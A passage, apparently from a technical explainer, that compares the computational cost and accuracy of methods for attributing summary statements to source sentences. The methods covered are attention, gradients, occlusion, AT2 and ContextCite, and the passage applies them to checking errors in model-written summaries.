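The best language model in the test, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an average F1 of 0.61 against the human matches. Matches of this kind cut the time people needed to check summaries of long documents by 30%. They depend only on the texts, so they would be the same whichever model wrote the summary.

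### What each method costs

The table shows the estimated extra computation for a 29-sentence article of 781 tokens, the average length in CNN/DailyMail. A forward pass is one run of the model over the text. A backward pass computes gradients and takes longer.

| Method | Extra computation |
|---|---|
| Raw attention | Almost none if the software keeps the weights |
| Norm-weighted attention or rollout | A few matrix operations on stored vectors or weights |
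| AT2 | Less than half a forward pass, after training |
| Input gradient | One backward pass per word or statement |
| Integrated gradients | Several backward passes per word or statement |
| Occlusion, by sentence | 29 forward passes |
| ContextCite | At least 32 forward passes |
| Occlusion, by token | 781 forward passes |

Training AT2 takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes, because it uses 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each. Deleting sentences takes 32 passes for every new statement, so AT2 saves compute only after about 2,000 statements. For a single wrong summary, deleting sentences takes less compute.

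The number of summary words also matters. Once the summary exists, a single forward pass gives the probability of every word in it, so the 29 passes for sentence occlusion cover the whole summary. Gradients need a separate backward pass for each word an analyst wants to explain, so explaining every word in a 60-word summary takes 60 backward passes.

Sentence occlusion is too coarse for some errors. The Harwick article mentions both Bell's support and Reyes's opposition in one sentence, so deleting that sentence removes both. Xu and Durrett make finer tests faster by first finding the two most informative sentences and then masking only the tokens inside them. This cut the running time of occlusion by 97% and slightly improved the results, but it can miss errors that combine information from other sentences. More recent shortcuts include using a smaller model as a stand-in. *Sketching Language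 Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are enough to approximate the effect of deleting each passage.

Attention saves the most time when compared with the most thorough methods. In the speech study, transcribing the English test recordings and storing the attention weights took about two and a half minutes, while computing the saliency maps took about 27 hours. For the largest model, the saliency maps took six to eight days.

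Deletion also works on models whose attention is unavailable, because it needs only the probability of the original output, regardless of how the model processes the text. Some layers in Qwen models use linear attention, which has no separate weight for each token. *Jevidence* notes that an analyst can't hide a passage from these layers by blocking its attention weights and has to delete it from the text instead.
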